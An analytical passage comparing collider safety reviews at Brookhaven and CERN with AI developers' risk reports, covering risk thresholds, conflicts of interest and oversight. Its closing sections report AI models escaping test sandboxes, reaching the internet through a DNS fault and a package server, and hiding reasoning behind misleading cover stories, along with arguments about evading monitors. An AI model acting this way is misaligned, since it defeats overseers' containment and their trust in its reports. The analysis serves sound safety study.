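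Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports one criticism of the survey, that speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The researchers also had no data comparable to the physicists' data on cosmic rays. But even a much lower figure would matter. If 5% is a thousand times too high, the risk is one in 20,000, or 400,000 expected deaths with today's population of eight billion. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%, which comes to nearly ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone.

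The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that public debate about AI often neglects a basic safety rule. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

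In the same way, Price thinks people who dismiss the danger from AI need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the risk, though he doesn't claim they were wrong about it.

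Price suggests taking the limit from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. But an air crash kills hundreds of people, not billions, and the same odds applied to AI would allow 800 expected deaths. By his own rule, the limit for AI should therefore be much lower.

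Price thinks it is reasonable to object that his rule could forbid almost anything. He would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm to separate real dangers from invented ones. He also replies that the estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, which answers people who dismiss the danger as too improbable to discuss. That reply helps less in deciding what to do, because a risk can deserve attention and still be worth taking.

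He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, as a precedent for relying on rough expert figures. NASA had no data from large statistical trials. Its managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on each launch, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and their family.

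Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-imminent decision to release GPT-5. He grants that a useful AI model is worth far more than five minutes, but adds that eight billion lives are worth far more than those in one car, that nobody knows the probability of disaster, and that the taxi driver, unlike OpenAI, asked first.

He is more cautious than Kent about arguing from expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. He would ignore a risk of 10⁻³⁰, because crossing the street probably has a greater chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. In 1914, for example, wrong turns and chance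 meetings in Sarajevo helped to start a world war.

Counting future generations would strengthen Häggström's case, but he now considers it an impractical detour, since people don't need to care about the distant future to object to a technology that might kill them by 2030.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He gave his own as 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give an exact figure for himself, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

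He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Aaronson's figure was for AI development as a whole, so the combined risk of all the releases would have to stay within it.

### What AI's benefits could justify

Economists have tried to work out how much risk AI's benefits could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) supposes that AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so under these assumptions the benefit of using the AI outweighs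 the risk.

As they get richer, they have more to lose. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and they should stop. When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly (Jones uses a logarithm), they should continue for 40 years, by which time their incomes would have risen 55-fold and they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, so they should never start.

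Jones also calculated the highest one-time risk worth taking. In the table, a higher γ means that extra income loses its value faster.

| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 2 | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

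Infinite income adds surprisingly little, because in these cases money can only make a life so good. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because people are then trading one risk of death for another, and extra years don't lose value the way extra income does.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy so many future lives. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same weighting can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because those future people would live longer too.

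Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. As he notes, many people feel that extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model in a paper also titled *The AI Dilemma*, allowing incomes to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a later estimate by Jones that averting catastrophic risk from AI would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

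### The cost of waiting

Starting RHIC a few years late was unlikely to cause any deaths, but delaying AI could, if AI would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rests his case for accepting a high risk mainly on this point. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient who will eventually die of severe heart disease and is considering an operation that could kill them immediately.

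His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

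Few people would accept what this formula implies. It depends only on the average, so it would also favour a plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, which would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Bostrom also tries versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. These favour somewhat longer delays, though seldom very long ones.

He treats delay as a third option besides building now and never building. When waiting makes AI safer, a delay is often best in his models, though usually of a few years at most. He prefers reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest with the actual system to study. This resembles the argument for learning by building and has the same weakness. His models place the risk of catastrophe at launch, but a sufficiently capable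 system might escape or manipulate its testers during the pause.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved every one of them, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's models make waiting look worse than this because they give everyone the same yearly chance of dying. With 40 years left on average, that chance is 2.5%, about three times the real death rate.

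Including future generations changes the sum far more. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, although in 2013 he estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. If their lives count as much as those of people alive today, a year's delay that loses 62 million lives is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about six in a billion. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving development underground or into the military.

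Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom can't escape responsibility for his conclusions by leaving future people for later work. He also doubts that the models describe what even living people want. He suspects most people would turn down a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. That is a guess, but it points to the issue of consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and the comparison with surgery leaves this out. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would rule out superintelligence. He would settle for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

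## Who reviewed the colliders, and how

As with advanced AI, nobody asked the world's population to consent to RHIC or the LHC. In each case the laboratory that built the machine chose physicists to judge its safety, published their favourable report and then switched the machine on.

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Who they were | When they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC committee | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists from MIT, Yale and Princeton | September 1999, revised May 2000 |
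| First LHC panel | CERN's director-general | Six physicists, one of them from CERN | 2003 |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group | CERN's management | Five physicists from CERN's theory division | June 2008 |

RHIC made its first collisions in the summer of 2000, and the LHC started in September 2008.

### The RHIC committee and its critics

Marburger appointed his committee in July 1999, when RHIC was nearly complete, and the committee dated its report 28 September. Brookhaven celebrated RHIC's commissioning on 4 October and announced the report two days later. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), Jaffe, the committee's chair, saw "no reason to delay" RHIC. Close to 1,000 scientists were due to work on its experiments.

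None of the four worked for Brookhaven, but some had a stake in the result. Johnson writes that three were experimental physicists who planned to use RHIC and later did. That count seems too high by at least one, because Jaffe directed a centre for theoretical physics and Wilczek was also a theorist. Even two is a lot for a four-person panel advising on whether its members' own experiments could go ahead.

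Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote the other main paper on RHIC's safety. They worked at CERN, which was planning a similar experiment with heavy nuclei and would face the same fear about strangelets. They still found a serious flaw in the committee's argument from the survival of the Moon.

In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), Francesco Calogero describes how their paper was published. Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, had led the Pugwash Conferences, an organization of scientists working against nuclear weapons, and accepted its Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. By his account, *Nature* rejected the paper because the topic was not of enough general interest. *Physics Letters B* received it on 2 November 1999 and accepted it the next day, which left very little time for anyone to check it. *Nature* then ran a reassuring commentary by two other physicists, who repeated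 the argument from the Moon without mentioning the flaw.

The committee's first version contained a worse mistake. It described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", and put the bound from Dar and colleagues at 100 million times below what safety required. That bound was two in a billion per year, so Kent pointed out that the second claim implied a risk of 20% per year would be safe enough. At that rate, the Earth would probably not last five years.

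The committee withdrew both statements in May 2000, a few weeks before the first collisions, and thanked Kent. It now based its case on theory and no longer claimed that cosmic rays alone gave enough reassurance. It also thanked Kent and Walter Wagner for letters about short-lived strangelets, the possibility that had undermined the supernova bound. Wagner was the *Scientific American* reader whose letter about black holes had helped start the controversy.

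Kent considered the revision scientifically adequate, but it troubled him that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had neither sought authorization again nor tried to tell the public that its case had changed. He understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report.

This complaint is fair even if RHIC was safe. Officials had approved the collider on the understanding that observation and theory each showed it to be safe, and the committee later gave up the claim about observation. Officials might well have approved the collider again on theory alone, but apparently nobody asked them to.

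### Three reviews at CERN

CERN described its first LHC panel as independent, although one of the six members worked there. The panel looked mainly at collisions between heavy nuclei. CERN set up a second group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, in 2007, after Unruh questioned the panel's argument that black holes would evaporate and as journalists and the public asked more questions. CERN never presented this group as independent. The members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann.

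The group took its case on black holes from the analysis by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano, who was a member, was assessing his own work. Giddings was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and listed only that affiliation on the paper. But CERN had approved him for a visiting position in 2006, before he began the analysis, and he held it in 2009. A visiting position is a much weaker tie than a salary, but readers should have known about it.

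In May 2008 the group's report and the longer analysis went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a permanent body that advises the organization's governing council. Five physicists signed the committee's assessment, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Neither the public nor most physicists had seen either document before CERN released them in June, less than three months before the LHC started.

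That left little time for outsiders to check a difficult paper and for CERN to act on what they found. Plaga posted his objections in August, and Giddings and Mangano answered a little over a week before the planned start. After the electrical accident in September, the first collisions were more than a year away. Casadio, Harms and Fabi wrote their paper against Plaga's first objection during that time. CERN had not planned this extra time for scrutiny and would have gone ahead without it.

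The claims also became stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on them, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The Scientific Policy Committee called the group's work "proof" and said it ruled out any possibility of danger.

Johnson is mistaken when he objects that the committee was wrong to cite the survival of the Sun. He says Giddings and Mangano had relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, but they also used the Sun for charged black holes. He does have a good case against the safety group's most quotable claim, that nature had already run the LHC's programme about 100,000 times on Earth "and the planet still exists". Giddings and Mangano had acknowledged that this argument fails for neutral black holes.

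### Experts with something to lose

Johnson asks readers to imagine a drug company that declares its product safe because five of its employees say so. The five rely on a study that one of them wrote with an outside scientist, who is about to start a visiting position at the company. Johnson thinks this would be a huge scandal and sees no reason why particle physics should have lower standards.

Better reviewers would have been hard to find. In his later chapter on judicial review, Johnson cites CERN's boast that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Many of the rest are their friends and colleagues. He also cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists and described them as a small, close community that put little value on outsiders' opinions.

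Particle physicists had reason to fear for their experiments. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas that would have been far more powerful than the LHC, after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. At the Oxford conference in 2008, Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

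A physicist with private doubts would also have had little to gain by speaking up. If the LHC ran safely, the doubter would look foolish. If it destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to credit the doubter. If the warning stopped the LHC, colleagues would blame the doubter for ruining their generation's main experiment, and nobody could ever show that the warning had been right.

This explains why doubters might keep quiet, but it doesn't show that there were any. Johnson's direct evidence of pressure is weak. For example, he describes a talk at CERN where Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser pointer. Ellis was laughing, and the remark sounds like a joke.

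Calogero's evidence is better because it comes from his own conversations. He found that most of the physicists he talked to, including friends, cared more about how their statements would affect public relations than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity. He thought the published reviews showed some of the same bias. Some colleagues who joked about the danger from colliders insisted that biologists needed outside oversight when manipulating genes. Even so, he was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts' unanimous conclusion.

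Defenders of the reviews often point out that physicists live on the Earth too and love their children. Johnson replies that physicists might still accept a small risk that other people would refuse, even though nobody suspects them of accepting a likely disaster. As evidence, he says the RHIC committee was comfortable with a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth. He took that figure from Kent, who later corrected it to about one in 10,000.

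More importantly, the figure was an upper bound, and the committee believed on theoretical grounds that the danger did not exist. Its remark shows that the four physicists were careless about how large a risk their bound allowed, not that they would have accepted a risk of that size to the planet.

Independence also did not guarantee a better review. The 2003 panel had five members from outside CERN, but it relied on a single argument about black holes that soon came into question. A CERN employee and a future visitor to CERN wrote the more thorough 2008 analysis. For RHIC, physicists at one laboratory with a stake in the result found the flaw in a report commissioned by another. The most useful reviewers knew the subject and were willing to look for mistakes, and some of them had such a stake.

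### "A foregone conclusion"

Johnson also distrusts how the safety case for black holes kept changing while its conclusion stayed the same. He thinks physicists may have been looking for arguments to support a conclusion they had already chosen.

He thinks Ellis seemed to confirm this in *Physics World* in February 2010. Ellis told the magazine that it was interesting to see why each new speculation about accelerators posed no risk, but that the answer always came back to cosmic rays. The magazine asked whether the safety reviews were therefore just a curiosity. "Correct," Ellis replied. "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews." He called them "a foregone conclusion", but added in the same sentence that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its safety arguments were valid.

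In context, Ellis seems to have meant that the physics was already settled, so a review could only explain it to other people. He was not admitting that CERN had told the reviewers what to find. The remark is still worrying, because someone who thinks the answer is obvious is unlikely to look hard for a mistake. It also makes the work of Ellis's own group sound easier than it was, since Giddings and Mangano needed a long analysis to extend the cosmic-ray argument.

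A series of different arguments for the same conclusion is weak evidence of bias. We should expect it if physicists are determined to call a collider safe, but also if the collider is safe and they keep finding better reasons to think so.

### Why CERN stopped talking about probabilities

The RHIC committee had published figures for the probability of a disaster, and critics had multiplied them by the world's population to calculate expected deaths. CERN avoided this with the LHC. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that CERN had told its officials to call the probability zero rather than very small.

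Engelen explained the policy using the example of a pen on a table. Under quantum mechanics, the pen has a tiny chance of falling straight through the table, but nobody has ever seen this happen. He worried that if a physicist casually told the public that a probability was "not identical to zero", people would hear a warning. Johnson rejects this example, as he does the dragons, because no critic was worried about chances of that kind.

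In August 2008 Ellis gave CERN staff a talk to help them defend the LHC. An audience member congratulated him on "very wisely" not using the word "probability". "Absolutely," Ellis replied. He then described contacting the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk of a disaster at no more than one in 50 million. Ellis obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

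Ellis had good reason to question the number, even if this sounds like pressure on a critic. One in 50 million is exactly the upper bound that Dar and colleagues had calculated for the risk from strangelets over ten years at RHIC. If Rees's figure came from that calculation, it was a bound for a different machine and a different danger. Without that explanation, most people would take it for the chance that the LHC would destroy the world.

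CERN was right to fear that people would mistake a bound for an estimate. The honest remedy was to explain the difference, or to say that nobody could calculate a meaningful probability. Calling the risk "zero" implies far more certainty than Giddings and Mangano expressed. It also removes any reason to ask how much risk would be too much, since zero risk is acceptable under any limit.

Johnson notices a similar advantage in how physicists describe the benefits. They admit that particle physics has no predictable practical use and defend it as a search for fundamental truth. Johnson quotes Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge who discussed RHIC in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Posner thought this apparent weakness in the physicists' case was a strength, because "it stumps people" who want to argue that the costs exceed the benefits. Critics can't compare the benefit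 with the risk because they have no figure for either.

### What open publication achieved

The best defence of the reviews is that the physicists published their arguments, so anyone could challenge them. *Reviews of Modern Physics* published the RHIC committee's revised report, and *Physical Review D* published the analysis by Giddings and Mangano. Kent could find the committee's errors because he could read its calculations. Despite his complaints, Calogero said the exchange between the RHIC committee and Dar's group had greatly improved understanding of the risk.

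Physicists outside CERN also supported its conclusion about the LHC. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics endorsed the safety group's report. Three physicists in Frankfurt wrote a paper with additional arguments for the LHC's safety. Rössler had said the world might end in about five years, and CERN turned to Hermann Nicolai, an expert on gravity at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to answer him. Nicolai found Rössler's argument invalid and self-contradictory.

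A professional society can endorse a report without checking it, so the endorsements are weaker evidence than the calculations in the additional papers. But few people had both the training to find a mistake in the main analysis and a reason to spend months looking for one. Plaga looked for mistakes in his own time while working for the German government. Giddings and Mangano never answered his second objection, and the review process did not require them to.

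### Lawsuits against the LHC

Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries, but no court heard expert witnesses argue about whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty with Switzerland protects CERN from lawsuits there. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request to stop the LHC, in a short email that gave no reasons.

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii without a lawyer. They argued that federal law required the government to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008. She ruled that American involvement was too small for the law to apply, and suggested that such disagreements should be settled through the political process. But she also wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

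In August 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on somewhat different grounds. It held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that allows someone to sue. It also held that, because the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, the feared destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the US government's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement.

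In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make the government use its CERN membership to keep the LHC from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court, which came closest to discussing the danger itself, rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen, and that a general distrust of physical theory was not enough. The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from explaining this, the court reasoned, because otherwise people could stop any research they disliked by inventing a suitable warning.

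This rule sensibly guards against invented disasters, much like the distinction between a real physical theory and a dragon. But it is harder to apply when the people best able to explain how a disaster could happen work for the organization that wants to run the experiment.

A judge who did reach the question of safety would have found little help in existing law. Johnson's closest precedent is a 1940s dispute in Kentucky, in which a railway company wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine, because the ground might slip and cause a fatal accident on the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because stopping would cost the coal company a great deal and the accident was not probable. The appeals court reversed this decision, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds," a rule that would also forbid running the railway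 if taken literally.

Weighing costs against benefits is the obvious alternative, and Posner concluded from such an analysis that RHIC was probably not worth the risk. Johnson shows how much the result depends on the value of a life. At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion. A risk of one in 50 million would then have an expected cost of

$30 × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = $600 million

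If a court also counted everyone who might live over the next five billion years, at $129,000 per person per year, the loss would be $3.87 × 10²⁴, and the expected cost would rise to about $77 quadrillion. But American courts generally award nothing for death itself, only for the victim's suffering beforehand and the losses of surviving relatives. If everyone died instantly, the damages would be zero. Johnson concludes that a judge can't use this kind of analysis to decide what to do.

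### Proposals for better reviews

Besides a risk limit agreed in advance, Kent wanted researchers to find out well before the planned start whether an experiment met it, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Acting on a review costs least before construction. Brookhaven's committee began work when RHIC was almost ready, and by then a finding that the collider was too dangerous to run would have wasted hundreds of millions of dollars.

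Calogero made the same point about timing and suggested a limit of one in a trillion per year. He also proposed two teams of experts, a blue team to assess the danger as objectively as possible and a red team to try to show that the experiment was dangerous. Each would then have to answer the other. As he understood it, builders and regulators of nuclear power plants already used roughly this procedure.

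A red team would address several of the problems with the LHC reviews. Its members could raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because that would be their job. They would have time to study a long paper, and CERN could not have left an objection like Plaga's unanswered. But a red team would have to recruit from the same small community and might go easy on its colleagues. It could also produce frightening scenarios that critics would quote without the replies.

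Calogero thought something was wrong if safety work received less than a few percent of what an experiment cost, though he admitted this might be naive. Johnson estimated that the LHC's hardware cost at least $10 billion, so even 1% would have been $100 million. The most important analysis of the LHC's safety took two physicists several months. Theorists could hardly have spent $100 million on the problem, but CERN could easily have afforded a second team.

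Johnson proposes that judges assess how far to trust the people making the argument, since he does not think judges can decide who is right about black holes. He says they should ask how new the theory is and how quickly it is changing, how many assumptions the argument needs, and what the reviewers stand to gain or lose. A short argument deserves more trust than a long one, because it leaves less room for judgement calls that bias could affect. Courts can also demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which could show whether anyone had withheld doubts.

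He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. In one book, the physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the danger from the LHC was small enough to ignore. She also argued there that experts had helped cause the financial crisis by ignoring unlikely events, and warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. Randall noticed this tension and wrote that she did not quite know how to resolve it.

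These questions help decide how closely to examine a safety case, but they are a poor way to decide whether a machine is dangerous. A safe collider and a deadly one could have the same reviewers, with the same careers at stake and the same complicated theory. Johnson's preliminary assessment was unfavourable to CERN, although he thought a disaster very unlikely. He took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC, and said a court should decide after hearing both sides.

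## How AI developers' safety reviews compare

The safety reviews at Brookhaven and CERN each covered one collider before it started, and the physicists could compare its collisions with natural ones. AI companies have to review a series of models, each more capable than the last, and a model may become dangerous while it is still in training. Their main evidence is the behaviour of the models they already have.

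### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one it kept for its own staff. Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

The most important of the argument's eight main claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", so they could not carry out a complicated harmful plan without revealing it in their written reasoning or actions. Anthropic also argued that its tests would probably have revealed any misalignment that affected most of a model's behaviour. It thought its monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from any misalignment that appeared only in certain situations.

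Like the safety case for the LHC, this one has layers, but they depend on one another much more. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts this. If the models did have strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims would fail too, because a model that can hide its plans may also pass the tests and evade the monitors. For the LHC, the survival of white dwarfs would still be good evidence of safety even if black holes did not evaporate.

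Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic considered enough dangers. The company examined eight routes to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself onto outside computers. Showing that those eight are unlikely does not rule out a route it missed. Weinberg had the same worry about nuclear reactors.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on Anthropic's internal version, which contained some examples that the public version left out. They called it "relatively lightweight", and they did not have the wider access to company information that Anthropic has since given METR.

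They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of anything Anthropic had done to align or restrain them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

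Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe only until the models improve. The argument from white dwarfs, by contrast, should hold for as long as the LHC runs at the same energy. The METR researchers' agreement covered only the models of 15 July, which were more than three months old by the time the researchers published it.

METR has previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while disputing the argument for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, reassured METR.

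METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on that section of the August report. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI learned about weaknesses in its safeguards when its models got past them. In July 2026, the company was testing how well some models could hack, in a system that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that AI agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages on an internal software package server and used the same server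 to reach the internet. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI said that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own policy required a pause. Kent had similarly wanted physicists to set a limit in advance, although OpenAI's limit was a level of hacking ability rather than a probability of disaster.

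The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

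OpenAI explained its new precautions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in a closed environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
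| External deployment | The public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. A person can also order a halt, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

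Internal deployment is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. An internal advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. 日本時事新聞 mentions outside testing only for the most capable models, and only before their public release.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the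 rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The two pauses are evidence against the fear that a developer would carry on whatever its tests showed. They are less reassuring about containment, because models got out twice in less than three months, and in September the model found the flaw before its developers did. An AI system can find a mistake in its own safety case by exploiting it, whereas Kent and Plaga looked for mistakes in the collider arguments by reading them.

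### What building has settled so far

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that their employees still disagree about the danger. The report was based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Building these models has therefore not ended the dispute, although supporters of the strong version of the argument for building expect the finished system to do so.

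According to these sources, the strongest models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

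Even these models don't surpass people in virtually every field, so someone who holds the strong version could reply that the real test has not happened yet. That is true, but then nobody can say in advance which model will count as the test, and the people who know the most capable existing systems best still disagree about whether to build the next one.

The weak version is better supported, because people did learn something from building. OpenAI discovered that its containment was leaky and changed it. But this kind of evidence may get harder to collect. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". If so, developers could have less evidence of danger even when a model is more dangerous.

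The report's sources are anonymous, and people who talk to a journalist about their fears are unlikely to be typical of the staff. The report shows that a serious dispute exists inside the companies, but not how many employees are on each side.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

CERN told its officials to call the probability of disaster zero. Anthropic was more candid and listed ways its report could be wrong, including that the models might have more covert ability than it believed, dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models, and models might recognize tests more often than it thought. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that its claims together implied a "very low" risk, which it raised to "low" because of uncertainty.

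This is the correction that Ord and colleagues recommended, expressed in words instead of numbers. Using words is honest when nobody has a reliable figure, but it makes it hard to tell whether the correction was big enough. With eight billion people alive, a "low" risk could mean anything from a few expected deaths to millions.

The argument-error formula shows what is at stake. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company's safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound, and the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it is. The total is

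0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%

or about 50 times what the company claimed.

METR found serious faults in Anthropic's arguments, so the reader's guess of a 10% chance that such a case is unsound may be too low. But METR still thought the risk was low because the models' abilities were limited, which is a reason to put the chance of catastrophe given an unsound case well below the reader's guess of 5%. That second guess has to rise as models improve. If it went from 5% to 20%, the total risk would rise to about 2%, even if the company's argument and risk figure stayed the same.

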